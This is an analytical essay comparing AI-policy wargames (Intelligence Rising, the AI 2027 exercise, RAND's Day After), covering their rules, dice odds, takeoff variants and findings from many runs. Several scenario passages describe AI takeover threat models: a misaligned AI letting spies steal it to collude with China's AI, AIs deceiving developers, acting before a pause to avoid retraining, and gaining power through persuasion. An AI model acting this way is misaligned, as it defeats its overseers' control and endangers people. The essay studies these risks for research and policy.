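According to the slides, a team can win Intelligence Rising by raising its hard power, soft power, cyber power or budget three points above the next highest score and keeping it there for a full turn. It can also win by safely developing a transformative technology, either AGI or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), which are specialised systems that can together do what a general one could. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero or if anyone develops a transformative technology without sufficient safety measures.

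According to CSER, the designers wanted these late additions to make sessions easier to evaluate and to keep the game focused on its main purposes. Players also need a reason to care, and a target gives them something to pursue when they don't know what their character wants. Many participants have some idea of what an American president wants, but Avin and colleagues found that far fewer know what drives a technology executive. They also argue that competition makes people more inventive, and that a role-play without surprising moves has little advantage over an essay.

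However, the slides also ask players to act as their character would, and a score can pull them away from that. In the same online session, the person playing China decided in the first turn to build up cyber power. China started with five cyber points to America's four, and a three-point lead wins. Real Chinese leaders may well want cyber power, but not for the sake of reaching a three-point lead.

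One of the American players objected that the game could end with one team winning or everybody losing, but not with everybody winning. The player had noticed that any winner was better than a catastrophe for all, but chose not to act on this because it would have spoiled a competitive game. The player wanted a version in which teams could aim for a shared victory. Gruetzemacher and colleagues themselves describe the game as "implicitly zero sum".

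A game designer who tried the Berkeley game thought it made little sense to define victory as controlling a given share of the world's data centres if superintelligence might kill everyone, but also thought a game with no way to win would be unsatisfying to play.

How much the scoring matters depends on what the game is for. A teacher may want students to feel the temptation to race, and a score reliably produces it. But a race under these rules is poor evidence that real governments would race, because the rules reward a team for pulling ahead. Goals written for each role are probably better for research. *AGI development role playing game* gives each group its own secret goals and makes declaring a winner optional, so two groups can both succeed if their goals are compatible, although the organisers still decide what China wants. The AI 2027 exercise has no winner, though hopes for a happy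 ending can distort play there too.

### Judgement or dice

Some wargames give adjudication to a separate group, called a white cell, partly so that players don't suspect the facilitator of bias. In a tabletop exercise, one person usually has to do both jobs. Rolling dice leaves that person less to decide, but how much less depends on the rule for using them.

According to the slides for Intelligence Rising, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 means success. The slides don't specify how many dice an action gets or whether one success is enough. For research, the 2020 version gave a team one die for each unit of talent on a project. For policy actions, the teams' powers help determine the result, so a stronger team presumably rolls more dice.

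Each die succeeds on two of its six faces, so it fails with probability 2/3. If an action needs only one success, it fails only when all *n* dice fail, so its chance of success is 1 − (2/3)ⁿ. The chance is much lower if the action needs two successes.

| Dice rolled | Chance if one success is enough | Chance if two are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% |

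Suppose China tries to steal Alphabet's best model and needs only one successful die. A facilitator who thinks Alphabet's security is good might allow one die, and one who thinks it is poor might allow three. Allowing three dice instead of one more than doubles the chance of theft before anyone rolls. The effect is greater when a plan has several steps. If China must steal the model, get it running and keep the theft hidden, the plan works 17 per cent of the time with two dice per step and 52 per cent with four.

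The rule also makes wild schemes too easy. When one success is enough, even the weakest attempt has a one-in-three chance, unless the facilitator refuses to allow it. If each of the four teams tries one such scheme per turn for five turns, six or seven of the 20 will succeed on average. The facilitator can prevent this by requiring two successes, or by using a ten-sided die as in the AI 2027 exercise, which allows a 10 per cent chance.

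The rule also affects research strategy. A company with four units of talent can put them all into one project or split them evenly between two. If a project needs only one success, splitting produces 1.1 successful projects on average, against 0.8 for concentrating. If a project needs two successes, concentrating produces more, 0.4 against 0.2. A player who works this out may spread or concentrate research for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

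RAND's exercises need no such rulings, because the players' recommendations don't change what happens next. RAND's writers already made all of these judgements when they drafted the second turn.

### Session length

RAND chose two hours and no preparation so that it could repeat an exercise with many different audiences. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) could therefore compare ten runs of a single scenario. A short session probably also attracts more senior people, and Robot Insurgency's players included former deputy secretaries. But if briefings take half an hour, 13 players share the other 90 minutes, which gives each about seven minutes.

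Intelligence Rising takes about four hours, including introductions and summaries. The extra time lets consequences build up. A team can sign a treaty in the second turn, suspect cheating in the third and abandon the treaty in the fifth. A Day After committee, by contrast, faces the consequences of its advice for no more than one turn. Multi-day wargames can be much more detailed, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that they take months or even more than a year to plan.

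Players may also act differently if they know which turn is the last. They then have no reason to protect a reputation or save resources, and may take a gamble that a real leader would avoid. Organisers can reduce this problem by not announcing which turn will be the last.

### Debrief and notes

In the Intelligence Rising debrief, players learn what was secret, assess how well their role did by its own goals, say which developments surprised them, and record any disagreement with how the facilitator resolved actions. Avin and colleagues consider this essential for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge. They also tell players in every debrief that the game assumes fast progress. A player who objects to a ruling at this stage can correct the lesson drawn from the game, but the ruling has already affected how the game played out. In the home-made version, revealing the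 secret actions is optional.

RAND relies more on its notetakers. They listen for the key issues players struggled with, the capabilities they wished for, and the playbooks (prepared plans) they thought somebody should write. Analysts then compare notes across runs. An agency can use the findings, but they will tend to be needs of these kinds because those are what the notetakers listen for. The notetakers also record needs that a discussion only implies, which mixes the analysts' interpretation with the players' views. Backcasting broadens the results somewhat because it covers the period before the crisis, when prevention might have been easier than any response.

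### The three formats compared

| | AI 2027 exercise | Intelligence Rising | RAND's Day After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual length | 3–4 hours, sometimes longer | About 4 hours | 2 hours |
| Players | About 12 | 4–12 | 10–16 |
| Game time | Up to about 2 years | Often 10–14 years | Two turns; one week apart in Robot Insurgency |
| Seats | Governments, companies, others and the AI | Two states and two companies | One US government committee |
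| AI progress | Follows a forecast unless players interfere | Technology tree and dice | Written into the script |
| Players' actions | Open-ended | Two policy actions per turn, plus research | Recommendations to the President |
| Secrecy | Hidden AI goals, thefts and deals | One policy action per turn; research | None between players |
| Results of actions | Facilitator's judgement, with dice if in doubt | Facilitator and six-sided dice | No effect on the next turn |
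| Winning | No winner | One team wins, or all can lose | No winner |
| Afterwards | Players compare what they knew | Secrets revealed, rulings challenged | First response reviewed, sometimes backcasting |

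## Variants with slower progress or a developer that is behind

The AI 2027 exercise takes its pace of AI progress from a forecast, so organisers who doubt the forecast can change the pace and play again. A "slower" game can mean four things: the same takeoff starts later, it starts on time but lasts longer, governments or companies deliberately pause development, or the gap between rivals changes. Changing the gap doesn't by itself slow AI progress, but it affects how long the leader can wait before rivals catch up.

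Even press reports on a single proposal confuse a pause with slower development. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that the United States and China delay superintelligence. Semafor called this a "temporary pause" of frontier research, while Axios quoted Larsen describing development spread over many years. Players would wait for research to restart in a game based on Semafor's description, but would face slightly better AI every turn in one based on Larsen's.

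### What each change means for the players

A takeoff that starts later changes the circumstances players face without giving them more decisions to make. In a game that opens in April 2029 instead of April 2027, the United States has a new president, both countries have more data centres, and China may make better chips of its own. Companies have more customers and more to lose. The AI starts out as capable as in the original game, but its developers have had two more years to learn how to test it.

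People disagree about how much a later takeoff would change the outcome. Some scenario writers who have worked with the AI Futures Project think much the same events would follow in 2030 or 2035, because the speed of the takeoff matters more than its date. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a personal essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more hopeful about late dates. It argues that humanity would probably be safe if it reached 2050 without handing control to AI, and that some planning should go into slow futures, where people would have to deal with problems such as climate change without superhuman help.

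A longer takeoff gives players more time to act. Congress can pass a law, and an agency can hire inspectors, before the AI they had in mind is obsolete. Companies have longer to copy one another. The AIs spend more time at a level where they can deceive people but can't reliably get away with it, so their developers have more chances to catch them. Governments and businesses also have longer to become dependent on AI. Voters may have lost jobs to AI by the next election, and a president may respond drastically. One reader of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement objected that the plan left out the possibility of the US government taking over the AI companies. A player would have plenty of time to attempt that in a five-year takeoff, but little in a nine-month one.

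Organisers need a reason for the longer takeoff, because the reason affects what players can do about it. A July 2026 report in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on parallel work could delay a takeoff even after AI has automated AI research. If some experiments have to wait for the results of others, a million extra researchers can't speed them up in proportion, and no government in the game can change that. A chip shortage would also slow research, but players could end it by building factories or breaking an agreement.

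In a deliberate pause, somebody has to persuade everyone else to stop. AI abilities then stay roughly level while chip production, spying and safety research continue. Government players look for secret projects and decide how to respond to suspicious evidence, while company players try to keep their investors and staff. The AI's player may expect the developers to use the pause to retrain or replace the AI. A misaligned AI then has a reason to act before the pause begins or to help someone cheat. Everyone also has to plan for the end of the pause, when more chips may be available.

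A larger lead lets the leading developer slow down without being overtaken, and gives the one behind more reason to steal, sabotage or ask for a deal. A small lead makes both sides afraid to stop, and may also give the AIs allies. In one alternative to *AI 2027*, two American companies are only a month behind the leader. The leader's misaligned AI lets Chinese spies steal it so that it can join forces with China's best AI. The US government also has the leader's AI and a rival company's AI test each other. When rivals are close, more AIs could conspire or be used to inspect one another, which is hard to represent in an exercise with only one AI player.

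### A start date that keeps moving

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier since it chose April 2027 for the opening turn. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming, was late 2029. His co-author Eli Lifland's median was early 2032. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, gives earlier medians of mid 2028 for Kokotajlo and mid 2030 for Lifland.

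The same update put the pace of real events at roughly 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*. The scenario was published in April 2025 and has a superhuman coder arriving 23 months later, in March 2027. At 65 per cent of that pace, the coder would take about 35 months and arrive in March 2028. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance starts its game in January 2028, which is close to this estimate. If the slower pace continued through the takeoff, that phase would last about 14 months instead of nine, so changing only the game's opening date would account for only part of the slowdown.

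In August the project moved its forecast dates slightly earlier, and in the autumn it moved them much earlier. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. The forecasters converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times, reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Less than three months before, their model's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at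 less than 4 per cent.

If the new forecast is right, the Montréal game has become a slow variant, because it opens with an AI that codes as well as a company's best engineers at a date when the forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the researchers too. Their methods still give dates ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Organisers therefore probably do better to specify exactly what the AI can do on the opening day, and to use the calendar date mainly to tell players who is in office and how many chips exist.

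### Fitting a longer takeoff into an afternoon

The April 2027 version covers nine months in turns of one to three months, so players get three to nine rounds of decisions. If the takeoff lasts 18 months instead, they get six to 18 rounds.

However, the session still lasts four hours, which leaves room for only six half-hour turns. For the slower game to reach superintelligence by the end, the facilitator has to make each turn cover twice as much simulated time.

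| Length of takeoff | Length of a turn in the game | Rounds of decisions | Playing time at 30 minutes a turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 1.5 months | 6 | 3 hours |
| 18 months | 3 months | 6 | 3 hours |
| 18 months | 1.5 months | 12 | 6 hours |
| 10 years | 20 months | 6 | 3 hours |

In the first two games, the AI improves by the same amount each turn, so players may not notice that the second is slower. But slow institutions can do more in each turn of the second game. A treaty that takes six months to negotiate uses up four of the six turns in the nine-month game but only two in the 18-month game. The variant therefore tests whether faster institutions would help, but it leaves out the other benefit of a slow takeoff, the chance to notice a mistake and try something else.

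Twelve turns would restore that benefit but take six hours. Organisers could instead shorten the turns in real time. The Munich group's ten-minute turns, each covering one month, would fit 18 months into three hours, though players would have to negotiate quickly. Organisers could also spread the takeoff over two evenings, with the same people in the same roles. If a ten-year takeoff has to fit into six turns, each covers 20 months, and the game starts to resemble Intelligence Rising, whose turns cover two years.

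### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose one developer is three months ahead of another, measured by the progress that human researchers would make in that time. If both work at human speed, the lead stays at three months. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, OpenBrain reaches ten times its normal research speed. If its rival still works at human speed, OpenBrain makes ten months of progress in each calendar month and the rival makes one, so the lead grows by nine. After *t* months, the lead is 3 + 9*t* months of progress, which is 12 after one month and 30 after three.

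The leader can use its lead to make time for safety work. If it stops completely with a 30-month lead, a rival working at human speed needs 30 months to catch up. But if the rival steals an AI that makes its research ten times faster, it needs only three. The leader can pause for the length of its lead divided by the rival's speed, so one theft can remove nine-tenths of that time even if the rival is no closer on the day of the theft. A president who knows only the size of the lead could therefore make a bad decision.

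These figures are upper limits, partly because the multiplier applies only to algorithms. If better algorithms normally provide half of all progress, and larger computers the other half, a tenfold speed-up in algorithms raises overall progress by 5.5 times, and the lead after three months is 16.5 months instead of 30. Ideas also leak. The MIRI essay lists researchers who change employers, people who talk at parties, published results and espionage, and its author expects these to keep the leading American companies close together. The author also thinks China could draw level or move ahead by August 2027, with better algorithms making up for fewer chips. An organiser who puts China "behind" should therefore specify whether it is behind in algorithms or computing power, because stolen weights can close a gap in algorithms within a turn, while a gap in computing power takes much longer to close.

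Players also act on the lead they think they have, and they may be wrong about it. Or they may be unsure whether to believe a company's claims, like the committee in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario.

### Plan A and other published alternatives

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*, is a detailed scenario of deliberately slower progress. Unlike *AI 2027*, it is a recommendation. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two sides also enter what the writers call "mutually assured compute destruction", a variation on nuclear deterrence in which each side targets the other's AI computers.

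Plan A combines three of the four changes. Development stops, and the participating countries resume building more capable systems in January 2030, once they are confident in their precautions. The takeoff then lasts years instead of months. Because research is public, nobody keeps much of a lead. If players given this plan reach a good ending, organisers can't tell which of the three changes was responsible.

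The AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of open questions, estimates that cutting the computing power available for research to a tenth would make the takeoff about six times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to eight times. A game designer could apply this to a nine-month takeoff, which would then last about four and a half years, with a range of 32 months to six years. The range matters in play because a six-year takeoff would include an American presidential election, while a 32-month one might not, depending on when play starts.

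Plan A slows algorithmic progress more than it limits chips. Tom Davidson, a researcher who models AI takeoffs, has criticized this choice, calling the unused computing power "dry tinder" because a country that abandoned the agreement could immediately use it for research. The writers suggest a version that limits computing power instead, which they think would also be easier to enforce.

In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader objected to the public research because somebody might publish a method efficient enough to build superintelligence on modest hardware. The reader argued that governments should restrict what researchers may share. Kokotajlo replied that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, though he was open to them if there were enough political support. Another reader asked what would then stop the American and Chinese governments,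 both of which would know the method, from secretly using it. An exercise is well suited to this last problem because players who know the method can be asked each turn whether they still trust the other side.

The project lists four other plans that it would like people to work out in the same detail. In terms of the four changes, they are quite different games:

- Plan S stops all frontier progress for at least several years, until some condition is met. This is a pause, and players would argue mainly about when it should end.
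- A domestic-first plan has the United States regulate its own companies before seeking an international agreement. It slows the leader, so players would see the lead shrink.
- "GPU arms control" limits each country's stock or purchases of AI chips, which lengthens the takeoff.
- "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, puts frontier development in one international project and keeps everyone else well behind. It creates a very large lead on purpose.

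Europe's possible roles are clearer in *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank. In one of them, "Plateau", AI runs into technical limits and never becomes generally intelligent. American investment stalls, and Europe builds on open-source models until, by 2027, smaller and cheaper systems adapted to local languages are at the forefront. A game based on this scenario would give the Europe player plenty to do, whereas the organisers of the Berkeley game dropped the role for lack of useful moves. Part of the scenario is already out of date. It describes models that still struggle with basic reasoning in 2026, but by then Lifland and colleagues were revising their forecasts because AI had sped up AI research so much. A plateau could still happen, but an organiser would have to start it with much more capable AI.

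### The two games with a cautious government

The AI Futures Project has run at least two games in which one government is wiser than the games' designers expect the real one to be. Someone who played in both later compared them, without saying who played which role.

The first game used a scenario similar to Plan A. The American executive branch was much more competent, and much more worried that AI would destroy humanity, than the player expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause succeeded, and the humans won easily.

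In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance through AI. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved as the players thought they really would. The AI's player drew goals from the usual mixture, and the AIs won easily.

The two games differed in whether the government with more computing power was the cautious one. The United States had the advantage in both, so comparing them does not test whether humanity does better with China ahead or behind.

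The player explains that what a government will accept in a deal depends on what it expects without one. The United States could expect to win the race, at some risk of an AI takeover, while China could expect to lose. So when a worried United States proposed a pause in the first game, China was glad to accept almost any terms that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil refused to support it for fear of opposing Washington. When a worried China proposed a pause in the second game, it had nothing the United States needed. Even if China led in safety and put all its resources into catching up on computing power, it would still have no way to counter an American government and a leading company that didn't take the danger seriously.

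As an invented example, suppose American leaders value winning the race at 100, a safe deal with China at 60 and an AI takeover at zero. They are sure they will win unless the AI takes over, and they put the probability of a takeover at *p*. Racing is then worth 100 × (1 − *p*), so they prefer the deal only if *p* is above 40 per cent. China's opinion of the danger doesn't enter into this calculation, so China can be right about the risk and still fail to get an agreement.

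Kokotajlo agreed that China's position was difficult, but he thought it could have played more boldly, especially by pushing for a deal early. He wanted to play again to see whether China could win. In the invented example, China could act boldly by making the race less attractive. If a credible threat of sabotage cut the American chance of winning to 70 per cent, and losing was worth nothing, racing would be worth 70 × (1 − *p*). American leaders would then prefer the deal at any *p* above about 14 per cent. China could also try to raise *p*, for example by publishing evidence that an American AI had deceived its developers. However, a threat of sabotage might start a war, and American leaders might dismiss the evidence as propaganda.

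China also had only nine months. A bold offer in the first turn might have had a chance, but by the third or fourth turn the AI was probably already advising everyone who would have to approve the offer.

The AIs won in "Optimal China" largely through persuasion. Once they were capable enough, every important person needed AI advisers to keep up with the others, and the AIs used each conflict between humans to gain influence. The player noted that even an obedient AI can become dangerous this way, if people under its influence rewrite its rules to suit its values. But the player was not sure that real AIs would be so persuasive. If they are much less persuasive, the humans in the second game might have gotten by without a treaty.

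This suggests a second explanation for the difference between the games. A pause keeps AI from becoming more persuasive, and an agreement between the great powers leaves fewer disputes for an AI to exploit. The first game had both a pause and an agreement. Organisers could separate their effects by running a game in which the two governments settle their disputes while research continues at full speed.

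### Why two games cannot identify the cause

The bargaining explanation is plausible on its own, but the two results add little support for it because too many other things differed between the games. One group may have had a better negotiator playing the president. A few dice rolls may have decided whether a theft or a strike succeeded. The opening roll, which set the AI's goals, may also have mattered more than what either government did. If it gave the AI good intentions in the first game, the humans might have won without a pause, whereas the AI in the second game wanted power within ethical limits.

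Several written assumptions also changed between the first game and the second: the United States became less worried and less competent, China became more worried and more competent, and a different country proposed the agreement. Changing only a few assumptions is difficult even for writers who try to. The writers of the alternative scenario with two close American rivals kept the dates of *AI 2027* to limit the number of changes. They wanted to vary only the closeness of the race and the AI's willingness to resist being shut down, but they also made alignment slightly easier, the US government somewhat more competent and AI persuasion more important.

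Repeating the games would average out the luck, though not the differences in the written assumptions. Researchers can use Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, to work out how many repetitions are needed. Its *p*-value (unrelated to the takeover risk above) is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both versions gave humans the same chance of winning. Researchers often look for a value below 0.05.

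| Human wins in the first version | Human wins in the second version | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1.00 |
| 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.18 |
| 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0.02 |

One win and one loss are no evidence of a difference by this test. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as seven wins to three in almost one comparison out of five.

If the true chance of a human win were 70 per cent in one version and 30 per cent in the other, organisers would need about 28 games of each for an 80 per cent chance of a *p*-value below 0.05. With 12 players and four hours a game, that is almost 2,700 player hours, nearly twice what RAND's whole series had used by autumn 2025. A smaller difference would require many more games. This is one reason researchers have tried giving the roles to language models, which can play hundreds of games but may not behave like governments.

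### A fairer comparison

A better test of the bargaining explanation would change only who is worried about AI. In one version, the briefing would tell the American president that the chance of an AI takeover is high and tell the Chinese leader that it is low. The other version would swap the estimates. In both versions, the two governments would be equally competent, and either could propose a deal. The chips, the lead and the nine months would also stay the same.

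The AI would get a written card instead of an opening roll. For example, it might want influence but refuse to kill anyone. It would have the same persuasive abilities in both versions, and the other players still wouldn't know its goals. With a single card, the conclusion would apply only to that kind of AI, so with enough games the organisers could use two or three cards, each equally often in both versions. They would also need new players for each game, because anyone who had seen the card would know what to look for.

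Organisers should assign groups to the two versions at random. If the most experienced players all get the version with the cautious United States, the results of their skill could be mistaken for an effect of American caution. Each facilitator should run both versions equally often and set the odds of common actions, such as stealing a model or detecting a secret data centre, before the first game. Otherwise a facilitator who believes the bargaining explanation may unintentionally give American proposals better odds.

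The same design works for a longer takeoff. Running "Optimal China" with 18 months instead of nine would test Kokotajlo's view that China had a chance but not enough time to take it. Each turn would have to cover as much game time as before, so that China got twice as many decisions, and the session would be longer.

They would also learn more from each game if, besides the winner, they recorded the turn in which someone first proposed a pause, the terms of the offer, whether Washington accepted it, and how capable the AI was by then. A game could then test the bargaining explanation's prediction about acceptance even if the AI eventually won for an unrelated reason.

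## What facilitators and observers recorded over many runs

The largest published study covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, RAND has reported on 23 runs of four Day After scenarios, and the AI Futures Project has run its exercise more than 30 times. None of these organisers randomly assigned groups to different versions, and they adjusted their games along the way, so their records can show what tends to happen in a game but are weak evidence of what causes it.

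### The Intelligence Rising study

Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked back at almost 200 hours of games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Three of the four authors had run them. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, including some they ran together.

The study is based mainly on what these three people remembered. The team encouraged facilitators to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, by prominence. They completed the form for 17 games, or 40 per cent. For about a quarter of the games, the facilitator also wrote a report for the client.

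The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not run any of the games and collected the others' reflections. He first gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. Working alone, each facilitator listed answers to three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which storylines and strategies kept recurring, and how running the game had changed their own views. The three facilitators then met and sorted their answers into clusters on a virtual whiteboard.

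The facilitators wrote their lists separately, which kept the most talkative one from setting the agenda, but they had to rely on memory for games that nobody had written down. Some of the memories were almost four years old, and a game that ends in nuclear war is easier to remember than one that ends in a dull compromise. The facilitators had also exchanged lessons throughout those years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be. Most of the findings use phrases like "in most games" or "in quite a few games" instead of counts.

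The three facilitators also designed the game, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed its stories in particular directions. Their influence came from choosing the rules, ruling on players' actions, and later deciding which events formed a pattern.

The players were not typical of the people who will make decisions about AI. Seven games were for university courses, seven for think tanks or other non-profits, six for student groups, four for AI companies and two for insurers. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. In at least 10 games, most players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15 most were training to do so. Groups usually heard of the game by word of mouth, which kept it largely within circles already interested in AI risk. The players also tended to be young, well educated and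 affluent, and to come from Europe or North America.

In almost every game, at least one team became a champion of AI safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that this might reflect the players' own opinions, or that a team might be championing safety cynically to gain soft power.

### Races and last-minute safety work

When research is public, the technology companies almost always race. They compete for researchers and put most of their effort into basic capabilities. As the end approaches, they rush to staff the safety projects they have neglected, or try to get governments to pay for those projects. In most games, governments take part in the race through their companies, with funding, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority, governments race each other directly, which often requires taking over a company first.

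Several teams often reach transformative AI on the final turn. Each then rolls separately to see whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if any roll fails. If, for illustration, each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending falls from 80 per cent with one developer to 51 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) with three, even though no team has become more reckless.

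No team held back a finished system because of safety worries, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew the arguments about AI risk well, and the companies they played had spent much of the game explaining those arguments to governments. If about 40 teams had the choice and all went ahead, the rate of delay among similar teams under the same rules is probably below 7 per cent.

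But those rules reward going ahead, and a team gains nothing by waiting on the last turn. Players were more willing to stop earlier in the game, and in some games they paused development before anyone had built transformative AI. These pauses often led to a better ending, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic".

### Blocs and takeovers

Players divide along national lines without being told to. The people playing China and its technology company often spend most of the game at one table, planning their actions together. The American government's players have to work harder and spend the early turns trying to win their companies' support. The companies want something in return, such as favourable regulation. The American companies are also much more likely than the Chinese company to deceive their own government.

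Joint organisations, such as an American industry body for AI safety, appear around the middle of the game. Towards the end, governments try to take control. China often nationalises its company, while the United States more often ends up in a partnership that lets the company decide when to deploy its AI.

The facilitators concluded that China has an advantage because it can coordinate its side more easily, but they had built much of that advantage into their rulings. When the American government tries to nationalise a company, it must pass extra checks that represent opposition in Congress or a legal challenge. Those checks may well be realistic, but because of them the games can't test whether nationalisation is harder in the United States.

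The same problem affects the contrast between a steady China and an unpredictable America. The facilitator rolls dice for American elections, and a change from a Democratic to a Republican president often wrecks earlier agreements. China has no comparable dice roll. Its players tend to act consistently and take safety at least as seriously as the Americans do, but most of them are Europeans or Americans imagining a Chinese leadership. The facilitators noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing a president of one party and a president of the other.

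Governments generally fall behind. Their players worry about disinformation or data protection while companies are already automating jobs or pursuing transformative AI, and global stability typically drops from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn. The decline is unsurprising, because the designers intended companies to outpace governments that failed to act early. It is more informative that players rarely prevented it, since they could propose any policy and many knew the subject. However, the limit of two actions per turn may have held some back.

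### Theft, failed deals and attacks by the loser

Theft of model weights or secret research methods was among the most common events across all the games. Early in a game, teams use their cyber power to spy on rivals and sabotage their research. Theft matters most near the end, when one bloc often leads in research and the other in cyber power, so a successful theft wipes out the research lead at once. Players who had worked carefully for several turns lost all they had gained because they hadn't protected their systems.

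Cooperation usually happens because a government imposes it, by creating a partnership or nationalising a company, and seldom through bargaining between equals. In the few games in which the two sides agree to slow down or develop transformative AI together, someone usually cheats. The facilitator may privately ask each party whether it will comply or try to defect, and at least one team with substantial research capacity tends to defect. Asking probably makes cheating more common, because it suggests the idea to players who might otherwise have kept their word.

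Negotiations often started only in the endgame, when there was too little time to settle the terms. The best results came when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on strict verification. Even then, the facilitator usually rolled dice to decide whether the AI was safe.

In quite a few games, the bloc in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing the race. Most of these attacks began as cyberattacks, but some were military, and in a few games somebody used nuclear weapons. Fighting never improved the ending. It destroyed data centres and safety research, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy their systems quickly.

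In many games, the other side launched these attacks even though the leader had done its safety work well, because it feared living permanently under the leader's values. Safety work did not remove this fear, since an AI that reliably obeys Washington could still be used to impose American values on China.

Taiwan came up often but rarely decided a game. In around a third of the most recent games, China acted against the island mainly to get control of its chip factories. This slowed the American companies without stopping them, and made both sides more suspicious.

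### How the facilitators changed their minds

All three became more worried about war. They already knew the argument that a country about to lose an AI race might attack, but in the games they watched players do it repeatedly. They now think that if a single AI system comes to dominate, an agreement protecting the independence of both democratic and non-democratic states is critical, because without one the side that is behind has too much to fear. They say they don't know how to stop the winner from breaking the agreement once it has the technology.

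They also became more accepting of a Chinese victory, provided that Western countries kept their autonomy. One reason is that, although they are committed to Western values, they would much rather see the West lose a race than see everyone die. The other is that games won by China often ended with safer AI, but this is a weak reason because it depends on how the mostly Western players chose to portray the Chinese government.

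The facilitators also changed their views on what might work. They no longer expect companies and states to contribute equally to safety research, and think it worthwhile for some to contribute even if others benefit without contributing. They now believe that informing or lobbying powerful people is not enough unless somebody changes those people's incentives.

Real events influenced the facilitators' views on the speed of AI progress more than the game did. By 2024, progress was closer to the game's deliberately fast pace than its designers had expected. ChatGPT also came out during these years, and all three facilitators were working on AI in their other jobs, so nobody can say how much of their change of mind came from running Intelligence Rising.

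### RAND's after-action reports

RAND's records are closer to minutes of a meeting, because they rest on notes taken during play. The four reports cover these sessions:

| Exercise | Crisis | Runs | Players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | China starts a crash programme for AGI, and an American company claims to have built it | 6 | Usually 10–16 per run |
| Robot Insurgency | Uncontrolled AI agents attack infrastructure and machines | 4 | 50 in total |
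| Viral Uplift | An AI-generated virus escapes and causes a pandemic | 10 | 119 in total |
| European exercises | Criminals use a government-backed AI for cyberattacks | 3 | 15–20 per run |

These 23 runs are a small part of the series. Girven announced more reports, including one on a scenario called Cyber Surprise, and an eventual comparison across scenarios.

### Two Moonshots and the value of being first

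Predd and colleagues found that players' advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who expected such an advantage wanted an aggressive response and would have bypassed the government's normal procedures to carry it out in time. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI but make a military crisis with China more likely.

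Players' recommendations also depended on which danger worried them more. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity recommended speeding up American progress or hindering China's, while those more concerned with safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage in return for an understanding with China.

An invented example shows how far the first question can divide people who agree on everything else. Suppose that speeding up raises the American chance of being first from 60 to 80 per cent and the chance of a catastrophe from 5 to 10 per cent, and that a catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 points. The extra risk is then an expected loss of 5 points, so the 20-percentage-point rise in the chance of being first justifies it only if being first is worth more than 25 points. A player who thinks the advantage would be permanent might value it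 at 80, while one who expects China to catch up within a year might value it at 5. They will give the president opposite advice, and arguing about the probabilities won't help because they already agree on them.

The players therefore wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would give its owner a durable advantage. This would be valuable, but it may be impossible in the middle of a crisis, because the answer depends on how fast rivals can copy the technology and what armies can do with it, and nobody has observed either. The exercise ends before China or anyone else has lived with the consequences, so it can't supply the answer, and its main value here is in identifying the disagreement.

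Players disagreed partly because they meant different things by AGI, which affected how much time they thought they had. The government might have years to adapt to an AI that can do any intellectual task about as well as a person, but only weeks if AGI means a system that will soon improve itself far beyond human ability.

Players agreed more readily on ways to help AI companies. They often favoured investment and looser energy regulations, and saw opportunities to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data. All of these would speed up AI development, so a committee could recommend much of what a race requires without ever deciding whether it wanted to race.

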